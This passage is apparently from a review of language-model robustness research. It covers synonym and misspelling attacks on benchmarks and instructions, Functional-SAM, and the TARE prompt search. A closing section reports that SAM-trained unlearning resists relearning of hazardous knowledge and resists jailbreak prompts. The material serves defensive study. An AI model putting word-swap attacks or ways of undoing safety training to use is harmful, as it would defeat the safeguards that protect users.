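Part of this loss probably comes from swaps that damaged the questions. In one published example, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". Even a student who knew the theories might hesitate over these options. Llama was instructed to preserve technical terms, but the study reports no human check that it did. On SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage and the answer stayed unchanged, a word-overlap score fell by only 3.4 points.

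Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU and concluded that they were less robust there. But a model that mostly guesses has little accuracy to lose. Guessing gives 25%, so a fairer measure divides the loss by the accuracy above that level:

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss in points | Loss as a share of accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
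| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure the larger models are slightly more robust. The shares would also be similar if the swaps had made roughly one question in six unanswerable for every model.

Automatic grading has the same problem. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that synonym swaps in students' answers reduced a language model's reliability more than typing errors or paraphrases did. Some of the swaps changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a lower mark could be correct.

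Both benchmarks measure how accurate models are on another person's wording. Unlike TextFooler, they do not search for the most harmful word swap, so accuracy against a determined attacker would be lower.

### Changed instructions

A large language model usually receives an instruction along with the text, and one badly worded instruction can affect every answer. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for the most harmful changes to instructions for three classification tasks, including SST-2. In one example, TextFooler changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion".

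Averaged over Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large, TextFooler's word swaps in the instructions reduced accuracy by 17.4% of its original value, and DeepWordBug's misspellings reduced it by 7.7%. Llama 3 8B lost 19.2% on average, compared with 5.9% for Flan-T5 Large. Developers normally write the instructions themselves, so these figures mainly show how much the choice of words matters.

The best remedies repaired the instruction before using it. Asking the model to restore the original wording, up to five times, reduced the loss from misspellings to 1.5% but the loss from word swaps only to 12.5%. The intended word is usually clear from a misspelling, but a synonym gives no sign that anything has changed. Fine-tuning the model for this repair task reduced the loss from word swaps to 7.2%, and training it to represent original and altered instructions alike reduced that loss to 11.3%.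 Agrawal and colleagues did not try weight perturbation.

### Why SAM does little in language modelling

SAM, which trains at the most harmful nearby weights, has helped when developers fine-tune language models. It does not help when a model learns to predict the next word from scratch. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trace the failure to the two factors of the gradient:

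$$\nabla_w L(w) = J(w)^{\top}\,\big(p(w) - y\big)$$

Here $J$ contains the slopes of the model's scores with respect to its weights, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. SAM favours weights where this gradient is small. Training can shrink the gradient by making the scores less sensitive to the weights, which changes $J$, or by changing the probabilities $p$. Changing the probabilities need not improve the model, because overconfidence also flattens the loss, even in wrong answers.

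Singh and colleagues measured how much each way contributed to the pressure towards flatness. In image models, the two contributed similar amounts for most of training. In language models, the probabilities accounted for nearly all of the pressure, and the two ways tended to work against each other. Tan and colleagues found that SAM *reduced* overconfidence in an image classifier, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

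The correction, Functional-SAM, takes the slopes at the moved weights but keeps the errors from the original ones:

$$J(w+v)^{\top}\,\big(p(w) - y\big)$$

Suppose a model has one weight, $w = 1$, and its score for the correct one of two answers is $w^2$. The score is 1, its slope is 2, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.731, so the error is −0.269. The ordinary gradient is the error times the slope, or −0.538. SAM moves the weight to, say, 0.9, where the slope is 1.8 and the error is −0.308. Its gradient is −0.554, so it raises the score more strongly than ordinary training. Functional-SAM multiplies the new slope by the old error and gets −0.484.

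The best version also scales the weight change the way the optimiser, AdamW, scales its steps. The table shows the loss on new text (lower is better) for models trained on an amount of text proportional to their size.

| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Functional-SAM with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
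| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | training failed | 2.61 |

For the smallest of these models, the flattest version was again not the best. SAM reduced the greatest curvature of the loss from 10.6 to 2.7 but gave the worst predictions, while Functional-SAM reduced it only to 6.2 and gave the best.

The gains are consistent but small for a method that doubles the computation per step. In a separate set of runs, AdamW's loss at 117.9 million parameters was 3.28 after training on roughly half as much text as in the table. Doubling the text therefore lowered the loss by about 0.16, while Functional-SAM lowered it by 0.02. These experiments measure prediction on ordinary text, so they do not show whether the corrected method would make a model harder to fool with changed words.

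### Flatness in the wording of prompts

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, apply SAM's idea to prompts and leave the model's weights alone. Their method, TARE, looks for a prompt that still works after rewording:

$$\min_{q}\; \max_{q' \in B(q)} L(q')$$

where $q$ is a prompt, $B(q)$ is the set of its close paraphrases, and $L$ is the loss on the task. No gradient exists between one wording and another, so language models do the searching. Each round has four steps.

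1. One model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt. TARE tests them on three training examples and keeps the worst.
2. Another model sees the current prompt, the worst paraphrase, both losses and comments on the mistakes, and writes an improved prompt.
3. TARE tests three paraphrases each of the old and new prompts and prefers the prompt whose worst paraphrase does better.
4. It accepts the change only if the new worst paraphrase also beats the old one on separate validation examples.

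The first three steps test nine prompts on three examples, which takes 27 calls to the model per round and 324 over the usual twelve rounds. The fourth step can take more calls. For three of the four tasks, the validation set has 100 examples, so testing two paraphrases on all of them adds 200 calls per round.

A variant called ATARE learns which parts of a prompt are fragile and changes them less. This keeps the paraphrases close to the original task, but it also steers the search away from the changes most likely to do harm, whereas SAM steers towards harmful changes.

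Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a counting task was 86.0% with a standard prompt, 88.6% with TextGrad (an earlier method of improving prompts), 91.0% with TARE and 92.4% with ATARE. The test set has only 100 examples, so differences of two or three points are uncertain. On a set of school mathematics problems, none of the methods improved on the standard prompt, with which Llama 3 8B reached 81.8%.

Wan and colleagues conclude that their prompts preserve accuracy under paraphrasing. However, their main results give the accuracy of each final prompt as written, which is evidence that the prompts are better but only indirect evidence that they are more stable. TARE also protects only the wording of the instruction, so an attacker who controls the text to be classified could still swap words in that text.

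### Safety training that is harder to undo

Weight perturbation has a more direct use when the weights will change. In 2025, Chongyu Fan and colleagues used SAM while training language models to forget hazardous knowledge, which brief further training can often bring back. Models trained with SAM were better at resisting both this relearning and jailbreak prompts, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training. This is some evidence of protection against changed inputs, but a jailbreak may add or rewrite any text, so the result does not show how such a model would respond to a few synonym swaps.
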